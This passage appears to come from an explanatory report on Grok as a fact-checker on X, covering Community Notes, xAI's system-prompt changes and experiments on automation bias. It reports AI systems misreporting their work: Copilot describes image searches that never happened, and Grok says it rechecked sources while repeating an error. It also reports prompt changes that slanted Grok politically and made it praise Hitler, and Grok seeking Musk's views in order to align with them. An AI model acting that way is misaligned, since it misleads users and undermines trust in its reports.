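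The finding about how many people see Grok's replies is firmer. The median reply had 44 views and no likes, reposts or replies, so usually few people besides the one who asked see the answer. The median doesn't reflect the rare answers that spread as screenshots, such as the one about Netanyahu's café video.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

Three professional fact-checkers hired for the newest version of the preprint rated 188 posts. Wack and Warren report that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. A fourth professional would presumably have agreed with them about as often, so the 57.9% figure doesn't mean that Grok was wrong about four posts in ten. With 188 posts, the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance.

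This doesn't show that Grok is as accurate as a professional, because it may make different mistakes. Suppose every professional gives the same verdict on 30 clear-cut posts out of 100. On each of the other 70, 60% of professionals choose one verdict and the rest split evenly between two others. Two professionals will then agree on about 61 posts. A judge that always picked the most popular verdict on the disputed posts would match any one professional on about 42 of them, so it could get 11 of the 30 clear-cut posts wrong and still agree with professionals as often as they agree with each other. Nobody has shown that Grok's errors follow this pattern, but the origin of the Minab graves photograph was the kind of question professionals could settle.

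Grok did worse in the February version, which used 100 posts. The Grok bot agreed with fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time, a statistically significant difference. The gap has since narrowed. More than half of the change comes from the fact-checkers agreeing less with each other, and the rest from Grok agreeing more with them.

In the February version, Grok also agreed with fact-checkers more often when the researchers reached it through the developer channel than when it replied on X. OpenAI and Google objected when Full Fact tested their models through the developer channel, but testing Grok that way would have made the product on X look better than it was.

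When Grok and Perplexity both rated a post, they agreed 52.6% of the time, and in 13.6% of cases one rated the claim true and the other false.

Renault and colleagues also tested whether the answers change people's minds, in an experiment with 1,592 Americans whose design they had registered in advance. Reading an assistant's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew the fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

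The bots' users were divided in the same way. People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Users from both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate. Studies using professional fact-checkers and crowds had found the same tendency, so it is not unique to the bots. But if each party prefers a different bot, a verdict from either bot may do little to settle an argument between Republicans and Democrats.

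### What people doubt

Wack and Warren took a random tenth of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and used one of four phrases, such as "is this true" or "fact-check this". The sample contained 47,899 requests, which implies about 8,000 a day from those phrases alone. Grok's median response time was 59 seconds.

Wack and Warren removed deleted posts and replies to other posts, which left 19,042 posts that Grok had judged true or false. Grok judged 51.4% of them true. Wack and Warren conclude that people who doubt a post are about as likely to be doubting something accurate as something inaccurate.

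This conclusion relies on Grok's verdicts being roughly right overall, but random verdicts would also label about half the posts true. To test this, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model check a sample of the same claims. Where it reached a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" answers and 80% of its "false" ones, so Grok's verdicts were not random, though both models may have relied on the same web pages. Renault and colleagues found much lower agreement between the bots, 52.6%, perhaps because Wack and Warren left out claims that Perplexity could not resolve and used only Grok's answers to requests that seemed sincere.

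If the conclusion is right, people doubt many true posts, and a fact-checker that looks only for falsehoods leaves half their questions unanswered. Professional fact-checkers mostly look for falsehoods. Wack and Warren calculate that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true".

Grok named a source or gave a link in 30.4% of its answers, referred vaguely to reports or searches in 59.8%, and offered no evidence in 9.8%. Hagin's advice to open an assistant's sources is therefore hard to follow for about seven answers in ten, although a user could ask Grok for its sources.

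### Pictures and videos

Only about 1,500 of the 30,390 answered queries (5%) were about whether an image or video was authentic, while nearly 90% were about whether a claim was true. The overall figures therefore mainly show how Grok handles written claims, and the 57.9% agreement rate doesn't measure its accuracy on photographs.

The 5% figure is probably too low. The four search phrases did not include "is this real", which many people use to ask about a picture. The model that sorted the queries also received only text, so it could have misclassified a question about a photograph as one about the caption.

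The share of requests to Grok that are about images also depends heavily on the post. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* examined 434 replies that tagged Grok under a post by California governor Gavin Newsom about the Los Angeles protests of June 2025. Nearly 68% of the requests were about the images.

Verification also takes up more of Grok's work during a war. From 12 to 15 June 2025, DFRLab collected 450,000 posts in English, Arabic and Spanish. Nearly 130,000 of them concerned the conflict between Israel and Iran, and almost half of those dealt with misinformation and verification, including AI-made videos and old footage.

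The man who posted the fake airport video insisted that it was real and challenged people to ask Grok. He tagged Grok himself, and it told him that the video was probably fabricated. Other users then tagged Grok 353 times and got 312 answers. Answers from the same minute could contradict each other. The only writing in the video was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic, but Grok claimed in different answers that it said "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport".

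Grok cited the video's Community Note 67 times, but some answers posted after the note appeared still called the footage real. Even the correct answers probably reached few of the people who had seen the fake. If each of the 312 replies got 44 views, the typical number in Bobek and colleagues' sample, they had about 13,700 views altogether, compared with more than 6.8 million for the video.

Grok's answers varied much less on a written rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab read more than 170 of them and found that Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim. One rumour and one video are too few for a firm comparison, but the difference fits other evidence that these models handle text better than video.

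### Compared with Community Notes

Community Notes takes much longer than Grok, but everyone who sees the post can read the result. Volunteers write a note, and X displays it only if raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample, 15.6% had a note written and 3.3% had one displayed. Only 55 of the 968 posts with a displayed note had one before somebody first asked Grok. The median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after that first request.

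X's rules also prevent the display of notes confirming that a post is true, though contributors can write them. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes on the posts in the sample. Raters marked these notes helpful in 60.6% of ratings, compared with 50.0% for notes calling a post misleading. X says it plans to make the confirming notes eligible for display.

Volunteers cannot display a note under a real video saying that it is real, which is a serious gap when people are calling the video fake, as they did with Netanyahu's. They can attach notes to the posts that make the accusation, but only one post at a time. A wrong note calling a real video fake can appear under the video itself, as happened with Netanyahu's outdoor video. Grok can tell a user that a video is real, but nobody else has to agree before it posts its answer.

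Some researchers suspect that Grok is replacing Community Notes. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok became available under posts to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all significantly below the projection. Renault and colleagues also saw a large drop in proposed notes and suggested that assistants may replace Community Notes more than they complement it, though they had no evidence that assistants caused the drop.

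Bobek and colleagues call Grok and Community Notes complementary. The people who tag Grok and the volunteers who write notes mostly deal with different posts. Only 4.9% of the 69,157 posts that people asked Grok about had received a note. Among posts that eventually got a displayed note, 85.7% had drawn a Grok request before the note appeared. Posts with more Grok requests were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note, once the researchers accounted for factors such as topic and popularity.

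That result is weak evidence against displacement, because people had asked Grok about every post in the comparison. If a volunteer stops writing notes because Grok exists, posts with one Grok request and posts with 50 both lose that volunteer's notes. Zhou and Hou's method can detect such a general decline, but it can't easily separate Grok's effect from the effects of other changes at the time. Their three baseline months included a US presidential inauguration, and note-writing might have fallen afterwards even without Grok.

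*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found heavy turnover among the people who write Community Notes. Only about 10% of notes were rated helpful enough to be shown, and that share was falling. Having so few notes shown gives contributors a reason to stop writing them, regardless of what Grok does.

Since September 2025, X has also let AI programs write notes, which makes the decline in human note-writing harder to see. AI-written notes rose from an average of 11% of the notes rated helpful in December to about 18% in early January, according to Indicator. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that most of the AI notes rated helpful were on posts where no human had proposed one, so they mostly add coverage. Human raters still decide which AI notes X displays.

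Grok may well have drawn some people away from Community Notes, but nobody has measured how many. If enough of them left, Grok's own answers could get worse. The airport case shows how much Grok benefits from a correct note.

Errors can also pass between the two systems, as when Grok repeated the unapproved note about MSNBC's protest footage. Screenshots of the note spread too, and CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) reports that Senator Ted Cruz based a since-deleted post on them. Someone who saw a screenshot and then asked Grok about the footage would have found the same error in its answer.

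### One company's instructions

Anyone can inspect the code that decides which Community Notes appear, and a note needs support from raters with different views. Grok's answers depend partly on its system prompt, the instructions that xAI places before a user's message. During 2025, changes to this prompt repeatedly altered Grok's answers.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's prompt instructed it to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. TechYes' *Grok blocked results saying Musk and Trump ‘spread misinformation’* reports that Igor Babuschkin, xAI's head of engineering, confirmed this and attributed the change to an employee. The instruction removed evidence for one possible answer, though it did not specify what Grok should conclude.

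In May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. IT-Online quotes xAI's statement that an unauthorised change on 14 May had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and round-the-clock monitoring, and said it would publish Grok's prompts.

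Fortune (2025) reported that in July a new prompt instructed Grok to assume that "subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. On 8 July Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. At the rate DFRLab had measured in June, Grok would have posted about 75,000 replies in three languages during those 16 hours, though most were probably not offensive.

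Willison (2025) reproduces the lines that xAI identified as the cause. One was an instruction to understand the "tone, context and language" of a post and reflect them in the response. This is a bad instruction for a fact-checker, because the context a post supplies is often what needs checking. Willison also points out that another line, about not being afraid to offend people, had never appeared in the history of xAI's published prompts, so outsiders who relied on those prompts could not have known about it.

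Musk also intervened openly. According to WUSF (2025), when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he said he would "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates, one of his own concerns. In June he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier. After the July change, Grok answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents since 2016.

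The New York Times tested these changes by running Grok with the prompts that xAI had used on different dates and asking it 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey organisation, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk’s preferences* (2025). A version sold to businesses without these instructions gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the instructions caused much of the slant.

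An owner may also influence an assistant without instructing it. xAI explained that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic, to align itself with the company. Willison reports that the company then added an instruction requiring "independent analysis".

None of these tests used photographs, but an instruction about which sources to trust can also affect judgments of whether a photograph is real. For example, Reuters's publication of the Minab graves photograph is useful evidence only if Grok gives some weight to Reuters. An owner who wanted Grok to doubt pictures from one side of a war might only need to tell it to distrust the agencies that publish them. There is no evidence that xAI has done this.

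Evidence also suggests that Musk's control over Grok is limited. PsyPost's *Grok’s views mirror other top AI models despite anti-woke branding* reports that Grok's positions on ten polarising statements were in line with those of GPT-5, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, found that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, both of which Musk has disparaged. Grok also rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than other posts, which Musk probably didn't request.

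In March 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, failed to get Grok to correct a mistake. A real video showed fire running along drainage canals in Tehran after Israeli strikes, but Grok said it was footage of a 2017 wildfire in California. Bier publicly replied to Grok, telling it to revise its answer based on the Community Note. RTÉ reports that Grok repeated the error and said it had checked its sources again. A system prompt can shift Grok's tendencies across thousands of answers, but it is poorly suited to correcting a particular one, and a public reply from an executive seems to carry no special authority.

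New models can also change the answers. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared conversations about abortion with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its answers to the opening question, whereas Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of users who presented themselves as strongly liberal. The newer model still adapted its position to conservative users but no longer to liberal ones. The audit cannot show why Grok changed, and outsiders can no longer query Grok 3 to test an explanation.

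Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, researchers asked Grok which candidate to choose in nearly 500 races. It recommended the Republican in 92% of them, while OpenAI's model leaned Democratic, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). Without web access, Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases, so its recommendations seem to have depended heavily on its search results. The researchers also found that some requests to Grok contained extra instructions that users couldn't see. The effect of these instructions is unknown, but their presence means that the prompts xAI publishes may not include everything Grok is instructed to do.

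## What people do with the verdict: experiments on following AI advice

xAI can shift Grok's answers by changing its instructions, but a wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. Psychologists were measuring how readily people follow a machine in the 1990s, using simulated flights. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short flights, steering with a joystick while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half of them had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid was right about 88 of the 100 events, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction about the other six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

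Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions (65%), although instruments on the same screen showed the instructions were wrong. Skitka calls this a commission error. The students also made omission errors, missing an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce (41%). Students without an aid missed only 3% of the same events. Someone checking an image makes a commission error by believing an assistant over the original photograph open in another tab, and an omission error by ending the search because a watermark check found nothing.

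The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it.

Skitka then tried several remedies on another 144 students. Working in pairs, seeing the word "Verify" added to every instruction, and being told in training that they must check did not reduce either kind of error. Students who were taught about the two errors and how to avoid them followed fewer of the six wrong instructions, 2.59 on average compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

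Experienced pilots made the same mistakes in a simulation described in Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000). Virtually all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, though they could have checked five other indicators. In a questionnaire afterwards, they wrote that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. People may therefore not use a machine's advice the way they say they would.

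### Deepfake videos and news headlines

Checking a video is harder than checking a gauge, because the viewer has no instrument that is always right. *Deepfake Detection by Human Crowds, Machines, and Machine-informed Crowds* (Groh, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) tested how people use a detector's advice in that situation. In the main experiment, 9,492 people watched short clips of unknown actors, half of them deepfakes, and used a slider to rate how sure they were that each was fake. They then saw the probability given by the detector that won a million-dollar detection contest and could move the slider again.

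The 304 paid participants identified 66% of the clips correctly on their own and 73% after seeing the model's prediction. Their accuracy score, which also reflects how sure they were, rose by 10.4% on average on the 40 clips that the model judged correctly and fell by 2.7% on the ten where it was wrong or undecided.

Accuracy fell sharply on some clips, which those averages don't show. The model gave a deepfake of the North Korean leader Kim Jong-un only a 2% chance of being fake. After participants saw that figure, the share who identified the deepfake correctly fell from 56% to 34%. For a deepfake of Vladimir Putin, which the model rated at 8%, the share fell from 70% to 55%.

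In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test with a chatbot and written news. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 real political news stories, half true and half false, each with a headline and a picture. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, people saw either no fact-check, a fact-check by humans, one by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed ChatGPT's fact-check.

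ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for 13. DeVerna and colleagues measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false headlines they believed. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. Compulsory ChatGPT fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

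The harm was clearer on particular headlines. Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the false headlines that it was unsure about rose by 9.1 points. Some readers may have taken ChatGPT's uncertainty to mean that the headline had passed a check.

The human fact-checks worked mainly by raising belief in true headlines, and ChatGPT had confirmed only three of those, so the gap between human and AI fact-checks does not show that people distrust machines. In the later experiment by Renault and colleagues, fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity did make beliefs more accurate, perhaps because newer assistants with web search can confirm more true claims.

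People who chose to see ChatGPT's answer were about 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that it had correctly labelled as false than people who did not. This doesn't show that reading the answer caused the belief, because participants decided when to look and may have done so mostly for headlines they already found believable.

### The arithmetic of selective reliance

A user's final accuracy depends on the assistant's accuracy and on how selectively the user follows it. For yes-or-no verdicts,

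final accuracy = q·f₁ + (1 − q)(1 − f₂)

where q is the share of verdicts that are right, f₁ is how often the user ends up agreeing with a right verdict, and f₂ is how often the user ends up agreeing with a wrong one. The first term counts right verdicts that the user accepts and the second counts wrong verdicts that the user rejects.

Suppose the assistant is right 80% of the time, and the user accepts 95% of its right verdicts and 85% of its wrong ones. The user's final accuracy is 79%, with 76 points from accepting right verdicts and 3 from rejecting wrong ones. That is slightly worse than the 80% the user would get by copying every answer. If the user accepts only half of the wrong verdicts, final accuracy rises to 86%.

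Selectivity matters most when the assistant is often wrong. Suppose it judges only 40% of pictures correctly from an event that began an hour ago. The less selective user then scores 47% and the more selective one 68%. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, their scores differ by less than two percentage points.

The formula also shows that people can become more accurate without getting better at spotting mistakes. If something makes a user 10 points more likely to accept every verdict, right or wrong, final accuracy changes by 10 × (2q − 1) points. Accuracy rises by five points when q = 0.75 and falls by two when q = 0.4. An experiment that reports only final accuracy therefore can't show whether its participants learned when to trust the advice.

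### Judging images with a machine's help

The experiments closest to asking a chatbot about a picture each leave out part of that situation. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, showed 390 people photographs and AI-made pictures of faces, each with a verdict of "real" or "synthetic" supposedly from a detector. The researchers had written the verdicts themselves and made half of them wrong. The study didn't use a chatbot, and the verdicts came without explanations.

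Participants agreed with about 71% of the "real" verdicts and 58% of the "synthetic" ones, averaged over the experiment's conditions. If people treat chatbots the same way, they are more likely to accept the verdict when a chatbot calls a fake image real than when it calls a real image fake. But nobody judged the pictures without advice, so part of the difference may come from people's tendency to think a face is real.

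Each participant used two supposed detectors and was told that one flagged 3% of real pictures by mistake and the other 30%. Among people who had not read about the dangers of deepfakes, the error-prone detector's "synthetic" verdicts persuaded fewer people (53% against 59%), but its "real" verdicts persuaded more (74% against 67%). Participants may have reasoned that a detector that raises so many alarms would rarely miss a fake. That would be sound if the two detectors were equally good at telling real pictures from fakes and differed only in how readily they called a picture synthetic, like some of the models in the portrait study. But nobody had told participants this, and a detector can both flag many real pictures and miss many fakes.

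The result for "synthetic" verdicts was reversed among people who had read about kidnapping scams and bullying with deepfakes. They accepted 63% of the error-prone detector's "synthetic" verdicts and 57% of the other detector's. Both groups rated the risk about equally at the end, so the reversal was not due to the stories having frightened these readers more.

These people followed advice from systems they did not much trust. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their trust in the two detectors at 3.6 and 3.75 and their trust in other people at 5.3. People who trusted a detector more were not significantly more likely to follow it. Opinion surveys may therefore be a poor guide to how often people accept an assistant's verdict, and few such surveys exist. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026), a news feature in the Journal of Medical Internet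 Research, reports that researchers know far less about how the public sees AI fact-checking than about how it sees human fact-checkers. What Zhou and colleagues found with machines is consistent with a study of human fact-checking by Cameron Martel of Johns Hopkins University. In that study of more than 14,000 Americans, warning labels reduced the sharing of false headlines by about 25%, and by more than 16% even among people with little trust in fact-checkers.

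In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged news headlines with images, some real and some AI-made, and then discussed each one with GPT-4o. The chatbot gave its reasons, could search the web and look for visual flaws, and was meant always to be right. The conversations raised accuracy by about 21 points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%. Together, these figures imply that people agreed with the chatbot about 94% of the time when it was right.

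Before the study, the researchers ran 55 items through the system and removed the six it got wrong. This protected participants from being misled, but the study therefore can't show how often they would have accepted a confident mistake. *Deciphering authenticity in the age of AI* has the same gap because it gave 292 people in Britain a detection tool's correct verdicts on disinformation images. Their willingness to change their answers depended partly on how realistic the image looked.

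Evidence about wrong advice also comes from face matching, in which people decide whether two photographs show the same person. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* describes an early experiment with labels from a fictitious algorithm, 60% of them right and 20% wrong. Wrong labels lowered people's accuracy even when the researchers had told them to ignore the labels. According to the paper's title, people rely on automation more under time pressure, and people scrolling through posts about a breaking event are often short of time.

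People also seem to give a chatbot's advice more weight than each other's. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate how much of a news article a human had written. The students relied more on advice from ChatGPT than on advice from their peers. The experiment used text, so the result may not hold for photographs.

### Explanations, confidence and warnings

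An explanation can make users more selective only if it helps them notice when the verdict is wrong. The models' explanations in the portrait study mostly did not do this, because they followed the verdict whether or not it was correct.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people see more of the reasons behind a machine's advice. They had 240 people assess used-car prices with an AI system that combined evidence from photographs and written specifications. Some saw only the combined advice, while others also saw what the system concluded from each source. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the two sources agreed.

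When people saw that the photographs and specifications agreed, they followed the advice more, whether it was right or wrong. They did not change their decisions when they saw a disagreement. Written explanations also made people more likely to follow both right and wrong advice. The explanations improved accuracy too, as the formula predicts for advice that is right three times out of four.

Grok's answer about the state dinner photograph was persuasive in the same way, because it cited several details that agreed with one another.

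Other experiments found that explanations can make AI errors harder to notice. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checking data that an AI tool had extracted from documents were less likely to detect errors when a language model explained the answers. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people labelled news with AI help, and their confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose whether the AI's label was right or wrong.

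*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence to the contrary. On logic problems from the American law school admission test, explanations by language models gave the best accuracy and helped people recover from errors more than expert explanations or probabilities did. This may be because a reader can check each step of a logical argument against the problem on the page, while a claim that a face looks too smooth is hard to check. If so, an assistant's explanation of a picture would be most useful when it points to something the reader can open, such as the original photograph.

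Research on sources partly supports this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Participants relied less on wrong answers that cited sources or had contradictions in their explanations. They may not have read the sources, though. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which participants clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time.

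Warren and colleagues made the evidence easier to reach. They gave 208 people AI verdicts on written claims, with two evidence documents that opened on the same screen, and asked them whether they would use each verdict or do more research. Participants rated the evidence as the most useful information they had, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used it less when they also had a written explanation, and those who trusted the system more tended to rely on the explanation instead. In a pilot without a time limit, people often concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make people engage with the verdict. The main study may therefore understate how much people use evidence that is easy to reach.

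Stated confidence helps only to the extent that it differs between right and wrong answers. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence differed little between them on the portraits. The detector that Groh and colleagues used was most misleading about the two political leaders, where it was also most certain.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with 400 people that tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced reliance on wrong advice in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing when to rely on the advice. In some conditions, people became more confident after choosing badly. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every answer, so it gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another.

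### Rejecting good advice

People who become warier of everything an assistant tells them also reject some of its correct answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) looked at cases where the AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People switched to the AI's answer only about half the time when it was right. They also switched in roughly a third of cases or somewhat more when it was wrong, depending on their experience with AI. Text explanations made people without such experience much more likely to switch, whether the AI was right or wrong. They accepted 77% of the right suggestions and 73% of the wrong ones.

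Suppose someone who is right 65% of the time alone uses an assistant that is right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs. When the two disagree, the person switches to the assistant's answer 50% of the time if it is right and 35% of the time if it is wrong. Their final accuracy is about 74%, which is better than working alone but six points worse than always copying the assistant. If the assistant's accuracy rises to 95% and the person switches at the same rates, their accuracy rises to only about 80%, and the gap grows to 15 points.

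The recruited participants in Groh and colleagues' experiment would also have done better by copying the model. They reached 73% with its help, while the model alone was right on 80% of the clips. But they could not have known that, and on the full set of 4,000 videos from the contest, the same model had scored only 65%, slightly below what the participants achieved alone on their sample. When the researchers averaged the answers many people gave after seeing the model's prediction, the result was better than either the model or the unaided crowd, so people's own judgments evidently contained information that the model lacked.

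Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together performed worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Some of that loss comes from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, but ignoring good advice also lowers the average.

On the portraits, refusing Sol's help would make an adult in their 60s about 27 points less accurate, and an adult in their 20s about four points less accurate. On crisis videos, GPT-5.5 did little better than guessing, so rejecting its advice would probably not reduce a person's accuracy. Advice to always trust or always distrust AI would therefore be wrong for some people.

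### Whether checking skills fade

People who let an assistant judge pictures for them might gradually become worse at judging alone, but the evidence for this is thin. In the most relevant study, by Rani and colleagues, participants took part in three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new items without help.

Accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fakes, and accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had only become more likely to answer "real", they should have done better on the real items, so they seem to have become worse at telling real items from fakes at that point in the session.

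But accuracy at the start of each session, before the chatbot was available, is a cleaner measure of lasting skill. It fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks. The plausible range ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so the drop could easily be chance. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger decline came at least partly from tiredness or short-term dependence just after using the chatbot, and that people recovered between sessions.

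The study also lacked a comparison group that judged the same kind of items for four weeks without a chatbot. Boredom with the task could have caused some of the decline. Only 67 of the 105 recruits were in the final analysis. The results suggest that people learned little from the chatbot that they could use alone, but they do not establish that the chatbot damaged a skill.

Practice without an assistant may not build much skill either. Groh and colleagues found no overall improvement as people watched more videos. The recruited participants became more likely to answer "deepfake", which made them better on fakes and worse on real clips by about the same amount. In *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), people got specific feedback on audiovisual deepfakes and then judged the clips again. They improved somewhat but still made many errors, including new ones. If people have little skill at judging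 by eye, they have little of it to lose by relying on an assistant. Forgetting how to run a reverse image search or contact a source could be a bigger loss, but none of these experiments measured that.

The way an assistant talks to people may affect what they learn. Rani and colleagues found that participants whose chatbot asked guiding questions tended to be better at spotting fakes before getting help, while those whose chatbot gave away the answer at the start tended to be worse. But the researchers tested many such patterns in a small sample, and the chatbot may have questioned people differently when they were already right, so the correlation doesn't show that the questions taught them anything.

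## When it is reasonable to take an assistant's word

People in these experiments often did better by following a machine, although they could rarely check why it was right. Philosophers disagree about when it is rational to believe something without being able to check the reasons for it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argues that it often is, and that nobody can avoid it. For example, he believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence. He could not collect the evidence for everything he believes, and he lacks the training to understand some of it.

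Hardwig argues that a person can rationally believe a claim without having the evidence for it, if they have good reasons to believe that someone else has investigated the claim and has that evidence. This holds even if they could not understand the evidence themselves. One of his examples is a 99-author physics paper on short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number. If it were irrational to believe work without checking it oneself, even the authors could not rationally believe their own result.

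Depending on an assistant is therefore not a mistake in itself. Hardwig argues that people who insist on judging specialised questions for themselves will usually end up with worse beliefs. He writes that a layperson who picks a lesser expert by mistake is still better off than one who picks none.

But B needs good reasons to think that A investigated, and Hardwig adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with somebody who has the evidence. When Grok repeats a Full Fact article, that person is the reporter who traced the picture. Copilot described image searches that had never happened, so its answer didn't rest on anyone's evidence. The two answers can look the same to a reader unless one of them links to its source.

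A model that judges a portrait by its appearance fits this account less well, because it has no investigation to report. But people can reasonably rely on a thermometer that has usually been right without supposing that it has reasons. The same could be true of a model, so its past accuracy matters more than its explanations.

Hardwig also lists reasons not to defer to an expert: the expert may have an interest in the answer, may be lying, or may refuse to admit a mistake. These reasons matter more to laypeople than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the argument itself. xAI's control over Grok's instructions is this kind of reason not to defer to Grok. If experts disagree and a layperson cannot rank them, Hardwig advises suspending judgment or accepting that the choice has no rational basis.

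### Goldman's five tests

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) is more hopeful about a layperson's ability to choose between experts who disagree. He describes five kinds of evidence the layperson might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track record.

Anyone can check some of the statements in an expert's argument, but not all of them. Gemini's objection to the state dinner photograph was that the fork and spoon looked warped and fused, which any user could check by zooming in. Users could also check Grok's reason, and it was mostly true, since the people and the room did match the dinner. But an altered photograph of the dinner would match just as well. Goldman warns that laypeople are often poorly placed to judge whether evidence supports a conclusion, and Grok's answer is a good example.

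Goldman also suggests watching how each side handles objections. An expert who answers every objection probably knows more than an opponent who answers none. When Novak asked Grok why Musk was holding his cutlery like that, Grok replied that he was holding it in a "casual, mid-gesture way". In a later answer it said that nothing indicated manipulation, but its only reason was the same match with the dinner. A user could paste Gemini's objection into a chat with Grok, but if Grok then changed its answer, it might only be following the text it was given, as models in the *VisualTrust* tests did. Goldman treats speed and smoothness as weak signs of knowledge in people, but they are no sign of it in a chatbot, because nearly every chatbot answer is quick and fluent.

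Benchmark scores are the closest thing an assistant has to credentials. They are public, but each applies to one version of a model and one task, and a high score on portraits is weak evidence that a model can judge edited news photographs. A company's own warnings about its assistant's limits can be more useful. Anthropic, for example, advises against using Claude to detect fakes.

Interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to find out about an expert. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Users know who owns Grok, but they can't see every instruction it receives. Ownership also doesn't explain every error. In the state dinner case, an assistant from Musk's own company said that a fake was real, even though it made Musk look foolish. Every company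 that sells an assistant has a commercial interest in a product that always has an answer, and this may be a more common source of error than who owns the assistant.

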